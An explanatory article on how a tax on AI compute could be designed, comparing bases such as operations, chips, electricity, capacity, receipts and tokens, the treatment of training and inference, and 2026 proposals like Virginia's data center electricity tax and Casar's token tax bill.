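# Designing a tax on AI compute: what to count, how to treat training and inference, and how to stop avoidance

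## What a compute tax is and what it is meant to achieve

A compute tax is a tax on the computing work used to build and run artificial intelligence, or on the things that work depends on, such as specialised chips, electricity and rented time in a data center. "Compute" means both the work and the equipment that does it. The idea grew out of the robot tax that Bill Gates proposed in 2017. In August 2026, Gates suggested taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text or other data that models process and produce, and that companies often use for billing.

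"Compute tax" has no settled legal meaning. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* uses the term only for a levy on the computing power that trains models, and treats a token tax as separate. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes such taxes, uses it more loosely to cover charges on both data center firms and buyers of AI products. In the broad sense all of these are compute taxes, though they fall on different people and change different behaviour.

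Training is the computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the very large collection of numbers that determines how it responds. Inference is running the trained model to produce output, which happens every time somebody sends a request. Engineers measure both in FLOP, or floating-point operations: one FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers with fractional parts. (FLOP here is a count of work done. The speed of a chip, in operations per second, often goes by a nearly identical abbreviation.)

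### From chip to bill

Suppose a small law office pastes a forty-page lease into an AI assistant and asks for a summary. The assistant runs on chips that a data center operator bought from a manufacturer and installed in a cooled building that can draw 100 megawatts from the grid. A cloud provider rents out time on these machines to the company that developed the model. That company had already used a great deal of compute to train the model, probably months earlier and perhaps in another state. The model processes the lease as about 25,000 tokens and generates a summary of a few hundred more. The firm that sells the assistant pays the developer for those tokens, and the law office pays a monthly subscription.

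A legislature could attach a tax at any of these points.

| Point in the chain | What the tax could count | Who would probably owe it |
|---|---|---|
| Sale or import of chips | Number or price of chips | Importer or data center operator |
| Running the building | Kilowatt-hours, gallons of water | Data center operator |
| Selling the building's services | Operator's gross receipts | Data center operator |
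| Renting cloud computing | Server hours, or the rental price | The renter, with the cloud provider collecting |
| Training the model | FLOP | Model developer |
| Answering the request | Tokens | Model developer or business customer |
| Selling the finished product | Revenue from AI sales | AI company |

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) covers much the same chain, from data centers and chips to AI companies and their products, and also includes employers, who would pay levies on layoffs or automation. One company often owns several links in this chain. When the same firm owns the data center, the model and the assistant, no sale takes place between them, so a tax on sales applies to fewer transactions.

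Each tax also needs a rate, which can be per-unit or ad valorem. A per-unit tax charges a fixed sum for each unit. If the 100-megawatt data center drew its full load every hour of the year, it would use 876 million kilowatt-hours, and at one cent each the tax would be $8.76 million. An ad valorem tax is a percentage of a price or of receipts. Assuming the same data center took in $1 billion a year, a 3 percent tax on its gross receipts (all sales revenue before costs are deducted) would yield $30 million. If the price of a token halves, a fixed charge per token doubles as a share of the price, while a percentage tax collects half as much on each token.

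### Who owes the tax and who bears it

In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) distinguish three concepts that people often conflate when they talk about who pays a tax. The taxpayer is the party legally liable for the tax. The remitter sends the money to the government. With an ordinary sales tax, the shopper is the taxpayer and the shop is the remitter. Incidence is the economists' term for who bears the cost after prices, wages and contracts have adjusted, which legislators cannot determine by statute.

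The clearest example is the tax on data center operators that Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed in August 2026. The committee's Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) predicts that the tax "would primarily be borne by those causing the data center boom". That may well be right at first. An operator whose customers are already waiting for capacity is probably charging as much as they will pay, so a new tax would reduce its profit margin. The prediction is less certain over several years, because lower margins mean fewer new data centers, and scarcer capacity rents for more. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a center-right research group, says in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that consumers would end up paying an AI excise.

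As Faivre and Cen note, a tax meant to make people use less of something works by raising the price for users. If the aim is instead to make large technology companies pay, that higher price means the tax has failed.

### What the tax is for

Faivre and Cen name three purposes: discouraging a harm, redistributing gains and costs, and funding oversight.

The textbook reason to tax an activity is to discourage a harm, an idea that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Some activities impose costs on outsiders that the market price leaves out. A tax equal to the outside cost of one more unit adds that cost to the price. Data centers are a plausible example. The utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of data center demand. To set the right tax rate, somebody would first have to work out how much of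 the $27 is due to data centers.

Redistribution asks less of the rate, which need not match any particular harm, and more of the base, which should sit where the gains are. Profit would be the obvious place. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali points out, which goes some way to explaining why proponents reach for tokens or compute instead. (Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell much of the infrastructure, are very profitable indeed.)

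Oversight is cheap by comparison. Faivre and Cen report that Congress set aside up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office for AI standards and testing. A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on a single 100-megawatt data center would cover most of that. Tobacco regulation is a precedent, since fees on manufacturers help pay for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate them.

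Much of the political interest in a compute tax comes from a fourth purpose, replacing lost payroll tax. Employers and workers pay payroll tax on wages, but nobody pays it on a model's output, so a company that replaces staff with software cuts its tax bill as well as its wage bill. The Congressional Budget Office expects the federal government to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion in corporate income taxes. According to Ramzanali, about three-quarters of all federal revenue comes from taxing labor. ITIF argues that the danger is remote. It calculates that labor's share of national income would have to drop five percentage points in a single year before tax revenue fell, and that over the past 73 years the decline has averaged about 0.1 percent a year. That's a fair description of the past, but people worry about AI because they expect it to change the pattern.

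These purposes also require very different amounts of revenue. A House bill, H.R. 10102, would tax data center electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, and its sponsor expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That would pay for federal AI oversight many times over, but it is only about a thousandth of payroll tax revenue.

Finally, some proponents want the tax to slow AI down. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who introduced a token tax bill in August 2026, told the *New York Times* newsletter DealBook that the aim was to remove the incentive to automate jobs and give workers time (interview reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens*, 2026). Slowing the spread of AI through workplaces is a different goal from slowing the development of more capable models, and a tax can do one without doing much of the other.

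Slowing AI also conflicts with raising money from it. The Tax Policy Center observes that a tax that sharply cuts AI use destroys its own base, and that one that raises substantial revenue probably leaves AI use much as it was. Sponsors can't fully achieve both goals, so they have to trade one against the other when they set the rate.

### How the purpose changes the design

If the tax is meant to address the strain that the 100-megawatt data center puts on local lines and power plants, it should apply to all the electricity the center uses. A megawatt used to stream films strains the grid as much as one used to run a chatbot, so separating AI work from other work would complicate the tax for no benefit. A token tax would fit this aim poorly, because a training run can draw the full 100 megawatts for weeks without producing any tokens for sale. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on electricity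 consumption rewards using less, while a tax on reserved capacity rewards steady and predictable demand, and utilities build for the capacity that customers reserve. Ohio already charges for reserved capacity without a tax. Its regulator makes large data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they contract for, whether or not they use it, for up to twelve years.

To replace lost payroll tax, it makes more sense to tax AI use, measured by tokens or by spending on AI services, than electricity. Suppose a company replaces a customer service worker earning $50,000 a year with an AI service costing $10,000. The employer and worker had together been paying 15.3 percent of the wage, or $7,650, in Social Security and Medicare tax. If the AI service used 5,000 kilowatt-hours over the year, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would raise $50. A tax on AI use would grow as AI replaced more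 workers, but it would need a rate of 76.5 percent on that $10,000 to make up the whole loss, because the service costs so much less than the worker. At any rate Congress is likely to pass, it would replace only part of the lost payroll tax, though the government gets some of the money back elsewhere, since wages the company no longer pays may become taxable profit.

Neither a token tax nor an electricity tax is well targeted at slowing frontier development, meaning work on the most capable models of the day. A token tax would reach the law office with its lease but not the developer training a larger model next door. An electricity tax would reach the training run, but also every web host and bank in the same building. The tax has to fall on large training runs themselves, which means counting the FLOP used to train a model and charging only above some high level. The weakness, which the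 Tax Policy Center also identifies, is that training keeps getting more efficient, so the tax on developing the same capability falls each year.

### The decisions, in order

Faivre and Cen set out the choices that anyone drafting such a tax has to make. Slightly regrouped, they run as follows.

1. Purpose. Everything below depends on it, and a tax can have more than one, so long as the drafter knows which wins when they conflict.
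2. Base. Officials must be able to verify the quantity from records. If the tax is supposed to change behaviour, it must also be a quantity the taxpayer can reduce.
3. Taxpayer. The candidates are the data center operator, cloud provider, developer, deployer (the business that puts a model to work) and end user.
4. Rate. This covers the choice between per-unit and ad valorem, and whether the rate is flat or climbs in steps. A tax on a harm should come close to the cost of the harm, while a tax for revenue can start from the sum the government needs.
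5. Exemptions. Small firms are the usual candidates. Every exemption creates a line, and some firms will rearrange themselves to stand on the right side of it.
6. Collection. Someone has to measure the base, file the return, send the money and face the audit.

The design of a compute tax also includes how the revenue is used, which is easy to forget. Unless the statute earmarks the money, it goes into the general budget, and a tax that Congress passed to fund oversight may not fund any.

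### Where the American debate stands

Support comes mostly from Democrats. Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wants an excise tax on data center energy, Casar wants to tax tokens, and Wyden wants to tax operators' receipts. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has also called for heavier taxation and warned fellow billionaires that without a good version they would get "a bad version designed by a mob", according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). The supporters' best argument is probably that a tax on AI insures against the possibility that AI replaces a great deal of paid work. If that happens, tax revenue from wages will fall just as more people need help, but revenue from the AI tax will grow. If it doesn't, the tax will stay small.

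Opponents include most Republicans who have spoken on the subject, ITIF, and many economists. The economists argue that compute is capital, an input that makes other things cheaper. Albrecht's *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* compares taxing it to taxing ladders to protect people who climb coconut trees with their bare hands, and argues that it is better to make ladders cheap and tax the coconuts. Korinek's *Future tax policy* (2026) is more open to new taxes but similarly distinguishes AI services that people consume from AI that serves as productive capital. In Congress, the more common objection is that AI development would move elsewhere. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota told Roll Call that if you tax AI "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". This objection is stronger against a tax on American data centers than against a tax on American customers, who are harder to move.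 Another Republican, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, was more favorable, calling the push to tax AI companies "not bad".

Bloomberg Government reported in mid-May 2026 that nobody had formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress. By the end of August, members had introduced several, including a Senate bill from Bernie Sanders for a one-time tax payable in company stock. In October, Wyden published draft legislative text, which the Senate Finance Committee announced in *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Virginia has enacted a tax on data center electricity, but no federal compute tax is in force as of early December.

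Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*) and plan a wave of AI and data center bills for January 2027 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*). Existing bills lapse with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A tax has a procedural advantage over other AI legislation because it can pass the Senate by simple majority through budget reconciliation, a special procedure for fiscal bills. President Trump can still veto it (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*), and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers.

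On November 20, Trump said he would block American companies from building data centers overseas or put a "tremendous tax" on those that do (Bragg, 2026, *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*). Such a tax would partly address opponents' warning that companies would avoid a domestic compute tax by building abroad. He had not yet discussed the idea with his officials, and only Congress can impose a federal tax.

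## Choosing what to count: operations, chips, electricity, capacity or receipts

Once a legislature has settled on a purpose, it has to pick a tax base, the quantity it will tax. The five serious candidates for compute itself are the arithmetic operations, the chips that do them, the electricity the site uses, the power capacity it reserves, and its operator's receipts. Chips and capacity are stocks, which an official can count on any given day, while operations, electricity and receipts are flows that build up over the year. The owner of an idle chip would still owe a tax on the stock but almost nothing under a tax on a flow. Albrecht, who takes the distinction from Korinek and Lockwood, thinks most proposals would tax the stock, which amounts to an ordinary tax on capital.

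To compare the five taxes in dollars, suppose the imaginary 100-megawatt data center holds 70,000 chips of the same class as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022. That leaves about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, roughly half for the chip itself and half for supporting equipment such as networking and cooling. The chips are busy for 80 percent of the year and draw no power when idle (real machines draw some). While busy, they run at 35 percent of their peak speed, and the operator rents them out at $2 per chip-hour. Over a year the site does about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP, uses 701 million kilowatt-hours and takes in $981 million. A 2 percent tax on those receipts raises $19.6 million, and each of the other taxes in the table raises the same amount.

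| Base | Rate that raises $19.6 million a year |
|---|---|
| Operations | 3.2 cents per 10^18 FLOP |
| Chips | 4.7 percent of the purchase price, for $30,000 chips that last five years |
| Electricity | 2.8 cents per kilowatt-hour |
| Capacity | $196,000 per megawatt per year |
| Receipts | 2 percent |

These rates raise the same revenue only at these prices. If chips rented for $3 an hour, the 2 percent tax would raise $29.4 million, and an electricity tax would need to be 4.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to raise as much.

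### Operations

There are two ways to count FLOP. The first starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 80 percent of a year is 25.2 million seconds. So the site does 70,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 25.2 million, or 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The second way starts from the model:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

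Inference FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The 2 is one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Training also needs a backward pass to calculate how each parameter should change, which adds about four operations per parameter, for a total of 6. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The site could do this in three and a half days, and the tax at 3.2 cents would be about $190,000. When the same model reads the law office's 25,000-token lease, it does 5 × 10^15 FLOP and the tax is less than a fiftieth of a cent.

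The model formulas are approximations. Many models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for those models only the active parameters count. The formulas omit the extra arithmetic that very long documents require. They also omit failed training runs, which the hardware method includes.

Data center operators know how many chips they have and how long each was busy, but only the developer knows the number of parameters and training tokens, and it often keeps them secret. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for taxing tokens, but notes that cloud companies already collect data on how much compute customers use and for what type of work, and concedes that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit.

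The share of peak speed is the hardest number in the hardware formula to verify. Anyone can look up a chip's peak speed, but the share achieved varies from job to job and usually comes from the developer's own software. A developer that reported 25 percent instead of 35 would cut its tax bill from $19.6 million to $14 million. Officials could assume the same share for every developer, but the tax would then in effect be a tax on chip-hours.

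Another problem is that the same number of operations can take more or less chip time, depending on how many bits the computer uses to store each number. More bits allow more precision, but AI models tolerate imprecise numbers well, so developers often use 8 bits instead of 16, or even 4. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so switching a model from 16 bits to 8 roughly halves the chip time. Some newer chips double the speed again at 4 bits.

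A statute could count every operation equally, so that switching number formats doesn't change the tax bill. Or it could weight operations by bits, so that an 8-bit operation counts as half a 16-bit one, which gives developers another reason to use smaller formats. American export controls already rate chips by multiplying speed by bit length. Either rule is workable, but the statute has to specify how it treats formats. Otherwise the hardware formula gives answers that differ by a factor of two or more, depending on which peak speed the official looks up. The statute should also say "operations" rather than "floating-point operations", because some models run on 8-bit whole numbers, and whole-number arithmetic is not strictly floating-point.

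Legislators would also have to decide which operations are taxable. Albrecht raises the cases of a graphics chip rendering a video game and a phone correcting spelling, and argues that any definition will be either so narrow that firms can avoid it by relabeling their operations or so broad that it taxes everything with a processor. A high exemption threshold for small users would exclude the phone, but it wouldn't settle which operations to tax in a large data center that renders films in the morning and trains models in the afternoon.

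### Chips

Chips are much easier to count than operations. The manufacturer has invoices, customs has import declarations, and the buyer records the chips as assets in its accounts. But the tax would be the same for a chip that runs all year as for one that sits in a warehouse. Firms would respond by using each chip more and keeping old ones for longer. If the tax were a fixed sum per chip, they would also buy fewer, more powerful chips. A tax set as a percentage of the price would mostly avoid this.

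Some counties in Virginia already tax the value of computer equipment every year. The AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* recommends two of them as examples. Prince William County raised its rate for all businesses from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100 of assessed value. Henrico County raised its rate on data center computers and related equipment from $0.40 to $2.60 in 2025.

These taxes are heavier than they look. The site's chips cost $2.1 billion, so the tax at the Henrico rate would be $54.6 million in the first year if they were assessed at full value. Assessed values fall as equipment ages, and if the county wrote the chips down evenly over five years, the tax would average about $33 million a year, compared with the $19.6 million in the table. A county that wrote them down faster would collect less.

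Ramzanali also lists tariffs on imported AI chips and fees on exported ones. In January 2026 the Trump administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips, but exempted those bound for American data centers, so the site would have paid nothing. A chip tariff meant to tax compute would have to cover the data center chips that this one exempted.

### Electricity

Electricity has the best records of the five, because utilities already meter it for billing. But a meter doesn't record what the power was used for, and even a full log of the site's work might not be enough to decide whether that use was AI-related. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity counts as AI-related when it produces search results that later become training data. An electricity tax therefore works best when it doesn't depend on what the power is used for. Firms can lower their tax by buying more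 efficient chips and better cooling, by generating their own power if the law doesn't cover it, or by moving to another state.

Virginia's tax is the main American case. *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as the country's first statewide tax tied specifically to data center electricity. The *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028. It applies to facilities that mainly store, manage and process data and have equipment to handle at least one megawatt, but not to those that mainly provide internet access or communications. Whoever pays the utility account owes the tax, which also covers power that a data center generates for itself.

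The site would owe $7.7 million a year. Spread over the hours its chips are busy, that is about 1.6 cents per chip-hour, or 0.8 percent of the $2 rent. A tax of that size seems unlikely to stop anyone from building a data center, but it could change smaller decisions. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, calculates that cutting a facility's load by one megawatt for a year saves about $96,000 in tax.

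Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data centers, so it still subsidizes them, though by less than before. The exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026), while the Virginia General Assembly expected the electricity tax to raise $600 million a year, less than a third as much. The gap is similar for a single site. At the state's general sales tax rate of 5.3 percent, the exemption saves $111 million on $2.1 billion of chips, or about $22 million a year over five years.

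The first payments were far below forecast. The State Corporation Commission, which collects the tax, told state senators in October that July and August had brought in about $26 million instead of the expected $100 million or so (Scott, 2026, *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*). At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is tax on about 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours instead of 9.1 billion. *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million* (Kutner, 2026) reports that officials were still "optimistic" about reaching $600 million a year. Late bills may account for some of the gap, which would then be temporary, but the state won't recover any shortfall that comes from overestimating how much power taxable data centers use.

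The simpler federal bill, H.R. 10102, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*. It would apply its one-cent tax to any facility that primarily holds equipment for digital information and has a capacity or peak load above one megawatt. The revenue would go in equal fifths to land and water conservation, affordable housing, hazardous waste cleanup, highways, and loan guarantees for energy projects. According to Salinas's press release, as carried by Capitol Releases, the tax covers both grid power and power generated on site. But the bill imposes the tax "on each data center" without specifying who has to pay, so it is unclear who would owe it in a building with an owner, an operator and several tenants.

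At one cent per kilowatt-hour, Salinas's projection of $1.76 billion a year implies 176 terawatt-hours of taxable electricity (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used that much in 2023. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours by 2028, which would bring in $3.25 billion to $5.8 billion. The bill would probably raise considerably more than its sponsor expects, unless the tax or something else holds back construction.

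Both rates are low compared with the tax on data center electricity that two International Monetary Fund economists, Hebous and Vernon-Lin, proposed in 2024. They proposed 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reflect carbon emissions, or 5.2 cents to reflect local air pollution as well. The site would owe $22.4 million at the lower rate and $36.4 million at the higher one. European governments have mostly raised electricity taxes on data centers by withdrawing discounts. The Uptime Institute reports that Sweden and Norway have ended their reduced rates, and that Finland was moving data centers to the general rate in July 2026.

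### Capacity

A capacity tax charges for the megawatts a site could draw, a figure that appears in its utility contract and usually in its permits. Since a half-empty data center owes as much as a full one, operators would reserve less capacity, fill what they have and perhaps install batteries to cover the peaks. The tax is useful if the worry is that utilities will build power lines and plants for customers who never arrive, but it is a very poor measure of how much AI anyone runs. Faivre and Cen also point out that an electricity tax grows roughly with the size of an AI company, while the burden of a capacity tax is harder to predict.

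The Virginia Senate proposed something close to a capacity tax before the two chambers agreed on the electricity tax. According to Bloomberg Law, data centers would have paid $35 to $45 per kilowatt for their diesel generators, depending on capacity and emission standards, and the state expected to raise $582 million in fiscal 2027. A site with 100 megawatts of diesel backup would have paid $3.5 million to $4.5 million. Backup generators are an odd stand-in for capacity, because an operator could avoid the fee by switching to batteries while reserving just as much power from the grid, although that switch would have been a success if the aim was cleaner air around data centers.

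Ohio's minimum charge for contracted capacity gives large data centers much the same incentive as a capacity tax. The money goes to the utility rather than the state, so it helps cover the cost of the grid but can't pay for anything else.

### Receipts

A receipts tax uses records that the operator must already keep for income tax, and it doesn't require anyone to define a FLOP or find out what a chip was doing. Like an electricity tax, though, it covers streaming and payroll software along with AI. It also misses the computing that a company does for its own AI service, although the Wyden proposal would estimate receipts in such cases.

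Wyden's proposal shows how quickly a simple tax base can acquire exceptions. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies. For all but the biggest operators, the tax would also fall by the share of equipment that predates 2024, so a data center with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20 percent less. On this evidence, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson are right to complain, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, that the congressional proposals add significant complexity to the tax code.

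The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, makes the more basic objection that a receipts tax ignores profit and so can exceed a firm's entire profit. If the site earned $200 million on its $981 million of receipts, the $19.6 million tax would equal about a tenth of the profit. If it earned $10 million, the tax would be nearly twice the profit. This is a real problem for young firms and those with thin margins. But taxes on operations, chips, electricity and capacity also ignore profit, so the objection is a reason to prefer a profits tax over all five and doesn't help much in choosing among them.

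A legislature can also tax the customer. Chicago treats rented cloud computing as a lease of property and taxes the rental price, at a rate it raised in both 2025 and 2026. Such a tax depends on where the customer is, so a provider can't avoid it by moving its servers to another state.

### When chips and models become more efficient

The H100 is an old chip by industry standards, and newer ones do more work with the same power. If the operator replaces all its chips with ones that are twice as fast for the same power and price, it can do twice as much work, or the same work with half the chips, electricity and capacity. The table shows the annual tax in each case, at the rates that originally raised $19.6 million.

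| Base | Same site, twice the work | Same work, half the site |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | $39.2 million | $19.6 million |
| Chips | $19.6 million | $9.8 million |
| Electricity | $19.6 million | $9.8 million |
| Capacity | $19.6 million | $9.8 million |
| Receipts | $19.6 to $39.2 million | $9.8 to $19.6 million |

The receipts tax depends on rents. At the low end, competition holds the rent at $2 an hour even though each chip does twice as much, so customers get the whole benefit. At the high end, the operator charges $4 and keeps the benefit. While demand for compute stays this strong, most operators would fill the site rather than shrink it, so the first column is more realistic.

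Better software, by contrast, can lower a FLOP tax without reducing the value of what the AI produces. Irwin and colleagues imagine a model that writes the code for a website in 1,000 tokens. The developer then improves the model so that it produces the same tokens with half the FLOP. The tax halves, but the website is worth as much as before and replaces as much human work. Irwin and colleagues conclude that tokens are a steadier measure of the economic value AI displaces.

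That's a good objection if the tax is supposed to replace lost payroll revenue. It has less force if the tax is about strain on the grid, because the improved model strains the grid less. The token tax they propose instead is also less steady than they suggest. It is a percentage of the billed price, so if competition halves the price along with the cost, the tax halves too. And when each website costs less to produce, customers may well order more, so total FLOP need not fall.

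The usual remedy for a per-unit tax that drifts is to index the rate, meaning that the statute adjusts it each year by a formula. This is difficult for a FLOP tax because improvements in hardware and software require opposite adjustments. The site sells 10^18 FLOP for about $1.59, and a tax of 3.2 cents is 2 percent of that. If faster chips halve the price, the tax becomes 4 percent, and the rate has to fall to 1.6 cents to keep the original burden. If better software halves the FLOP needed for each answer, the rate has to rise to 6.4 cents to collect the same tax per answer. When both happen at once, no single rate can keep both the tax's share of the price and the tax per answer constant, so the drafter has to choose between them.

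The index also has to be a number that officials can look up and taxpayers can't influence. Chip rental prices come fairly close. No comparable statistic exists for FLOP per useful answer, partly because what people ask of AI keeps changing. Casar's token tax bill instead links its rate to the official unemployment rate, as Leddy reports, so the tax would respond to the harm it is meant to address.

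Virginia instead caps the electricity tax revenue its general fund can keep at $600 million a year, the amount raised by taxing 54.5 terawatt-hours at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. The state must refund anything above that, after administrative costs, to operators in proportion to what they paid. If taxable consumption reached 109 terawatt-hours, operators would get about half their money back, and the effective rate would be roughly 0.55 cents. The cap makes revenue more predictable, but beyond that point the effective rate falls as data centers use more electricity, which is the opposite of what a tax meant to reduce strain on the grid should do.

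## Whether to tax training and inference differently, and how reporting thresholds fit in

A tax on chips, electricity, capacity or receipts falls on training and inference alike unless the legislature specifies otherwise. The choice of whether to treat them differently is harder to avoid with a tax on operations or tokens. A legislature can tax only training, only inference, or both at the same rate.

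Suppose a developer uses the 100-megawatt data center to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens. That takes about 10^26 FLOP, or two months of the data center's time. Serving about 100 trillion tokens to customers afterwards takes the same amount of compute. At 3.2 cents per 10^18 FLOP, the developer owes about $3.2 million for the training and another $3.2 million for the inference. The developer can keep serving a popular model for as long as people pay for it, so inference can become a much larger tax base than training.

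A training-only tax makes most sense for a legislature that wants to slow the development of more capable models without making existing ones more expensive to use. Few companies carry out training runs of this size, so the tax office would deal with only a handful of taxpayers. But renting the compute for this run costs about $159 million, and a developer willing to pay that is unlikely to cancel the run over another $3.2 million in tax. The rate would have to be many times higher to slow anyone down. Developers can also move training abroad more easily than inference.

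An inference-only tax fits the aim of replacing payroll tax because its revenue grows as people and companies use more AI. It also burdens developers of failed models less than a training tax, which they would owe before selling anything, because they would owe inference tax only as customers used their models.

Taxing training and inference the same way is the simplest option to run. The tax office needs to know how much computing a company did but not what it was for, and the company gains nothing by relabeling training as inference or the reverse. If the tax is meant to cover the cost of power lines, there is also no reason to distinguish the two.

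### The case for sparing business use

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, argue for taxing only the AI services that people buy for themselves, such as a chatbot subscription at home, rather than all inference. They would exempt AI that businesses use to produce something else, so the law office would pay no tax on its lease summary, though its client might pay sales tax on the legal bill.

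The reasoning goes back to a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. Under fairly idealized conditions, a government does best to avoid taxes that change how firms produce things. If a firm can prepare a set of accounts with $100 of labor or $95 of AI, it chooses AI. A 10 percent tax on AI raises that cost to $104.50, so the firm switches to labor. The accounts now use $100 of resources instead of $95, and the AI tax collects nothing. If the government instead taxes the finished accounts at 10 percent, the same rate applies to both methods, so the firm still chooses AI and the government collects $9.50.

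Taxes on inputs also pile up. If a cloud provider, a model developer and an app company each add a 3 percent tax and pass it on in full, $100 of computing costs the final customer $109.27, before anyone adds a profit margin. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, compare a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. Anthropic had no input into the analysis.)

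Their advice depends on how far AI has gone. While AI is displacing workers but people still consume most of what the economy makes, they expect consumption taxes to take over from taxes on labor. Irwin and colleagues reproduce their formula for the most that labor taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when it pays less. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling falls from 46 percent of GDP when α is 40 percent to under 10 percent when α is 90 percent.

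In a later stage, AI systems would own so much, and reinvest so much of their earnings, that taxes on human consumption would miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax compute and other AI capital directly. In their simplest model, the best annual rate is one minus the weight people give to next year's consumption relative to this year's, so a weight of 0.96 gives a rate of 4 percent.

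A tax on final services misses compute that is never sold as one. A developer may spend months running a model to write its own code, test its own ideas or train a successor without selling any tokens, and a bank can run a downloaded model for its own staff without buying any. Korinek and Lockwood see this gap as a merit, because development and in-house use are both production. It would be a flaw if the tax were meant to slow development or to replace the payroll tax that the bank's former employees used to pay.

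Their argument is also about raising revenue, and they mostly set aside taxes meant to change behaviour. But they accept one reason to tax business use, from work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. When it is costly to compensate displaced workers through taxes and benefits, a government can do better by discouraging technology that replaces workers and encouraging technology that makes them more productive. This reason no longer applies once labor has lost most of its value, so the case for taxing business use is strongest early on, well before mass unemployment.

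### Two token taxes

Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting sales between businesses, and would apply their percentage tax on token bills only to AI companies above a revenue threshold. The tax would depend on where the customer is, so a country with no AI developers of its own could still collect it.

The business exemption conflicts with their reason for the tax. They present the tax as a form of robot tax, meant to remove a company's tax incentive to choose AI over workers, but the buyer in that case is a business. When AI replaces the $50,000 customer service worker, the government loses the $7,650 in payroll tax and collects nothing from the token tax, while someone chatting to the same model at home pays the full tax. This is a reasonable consumption tax, but it does very little about automation.

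Casar's bill, H.R. 10044, taxes business use on purpose. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), describes a tax on "token usage", but tokens are only half of the calculation. The tax would fall on certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. According to a summary of the bill, PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, they would work out two amounts each year and owe the larger:

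- 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens they processed
- 3 percent of the money they received for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies

Suppose the developer sells its 100 trillion tokens at $5 per million, for $500 million. The token amount is $10 million and the revenue amount is $15 million, so it owes the larger, $15 million. At these rates, the token amount is larger only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the developer's revenue. If the developer gave half the tokens away through a free chatbot, its revenue would fall to $250 million and the revenue amount to $7.5 million, so it would owe the token amount of $10 million.

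In the DealBook interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar says the two amounts stop companies from gaming the tax by changing the definition of a token. But a tax on the value of tokens is already fairly safe from that. If a company makes each token twice as long and charges twice as much for it, the total value stays the same. The rule looks more useful against free and discounted services.

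A fixed charge per token would be open to this kind of gaming, and its rate would also be easy to get badly wrong. Bloomberg Government reports that Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed a tax of "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" that large AI companies process. At $5 per million tokens, one token costs a two-thousandth of a cent, so if the unit were a token, a tax of a tenth of a cent would be 200 times the price.

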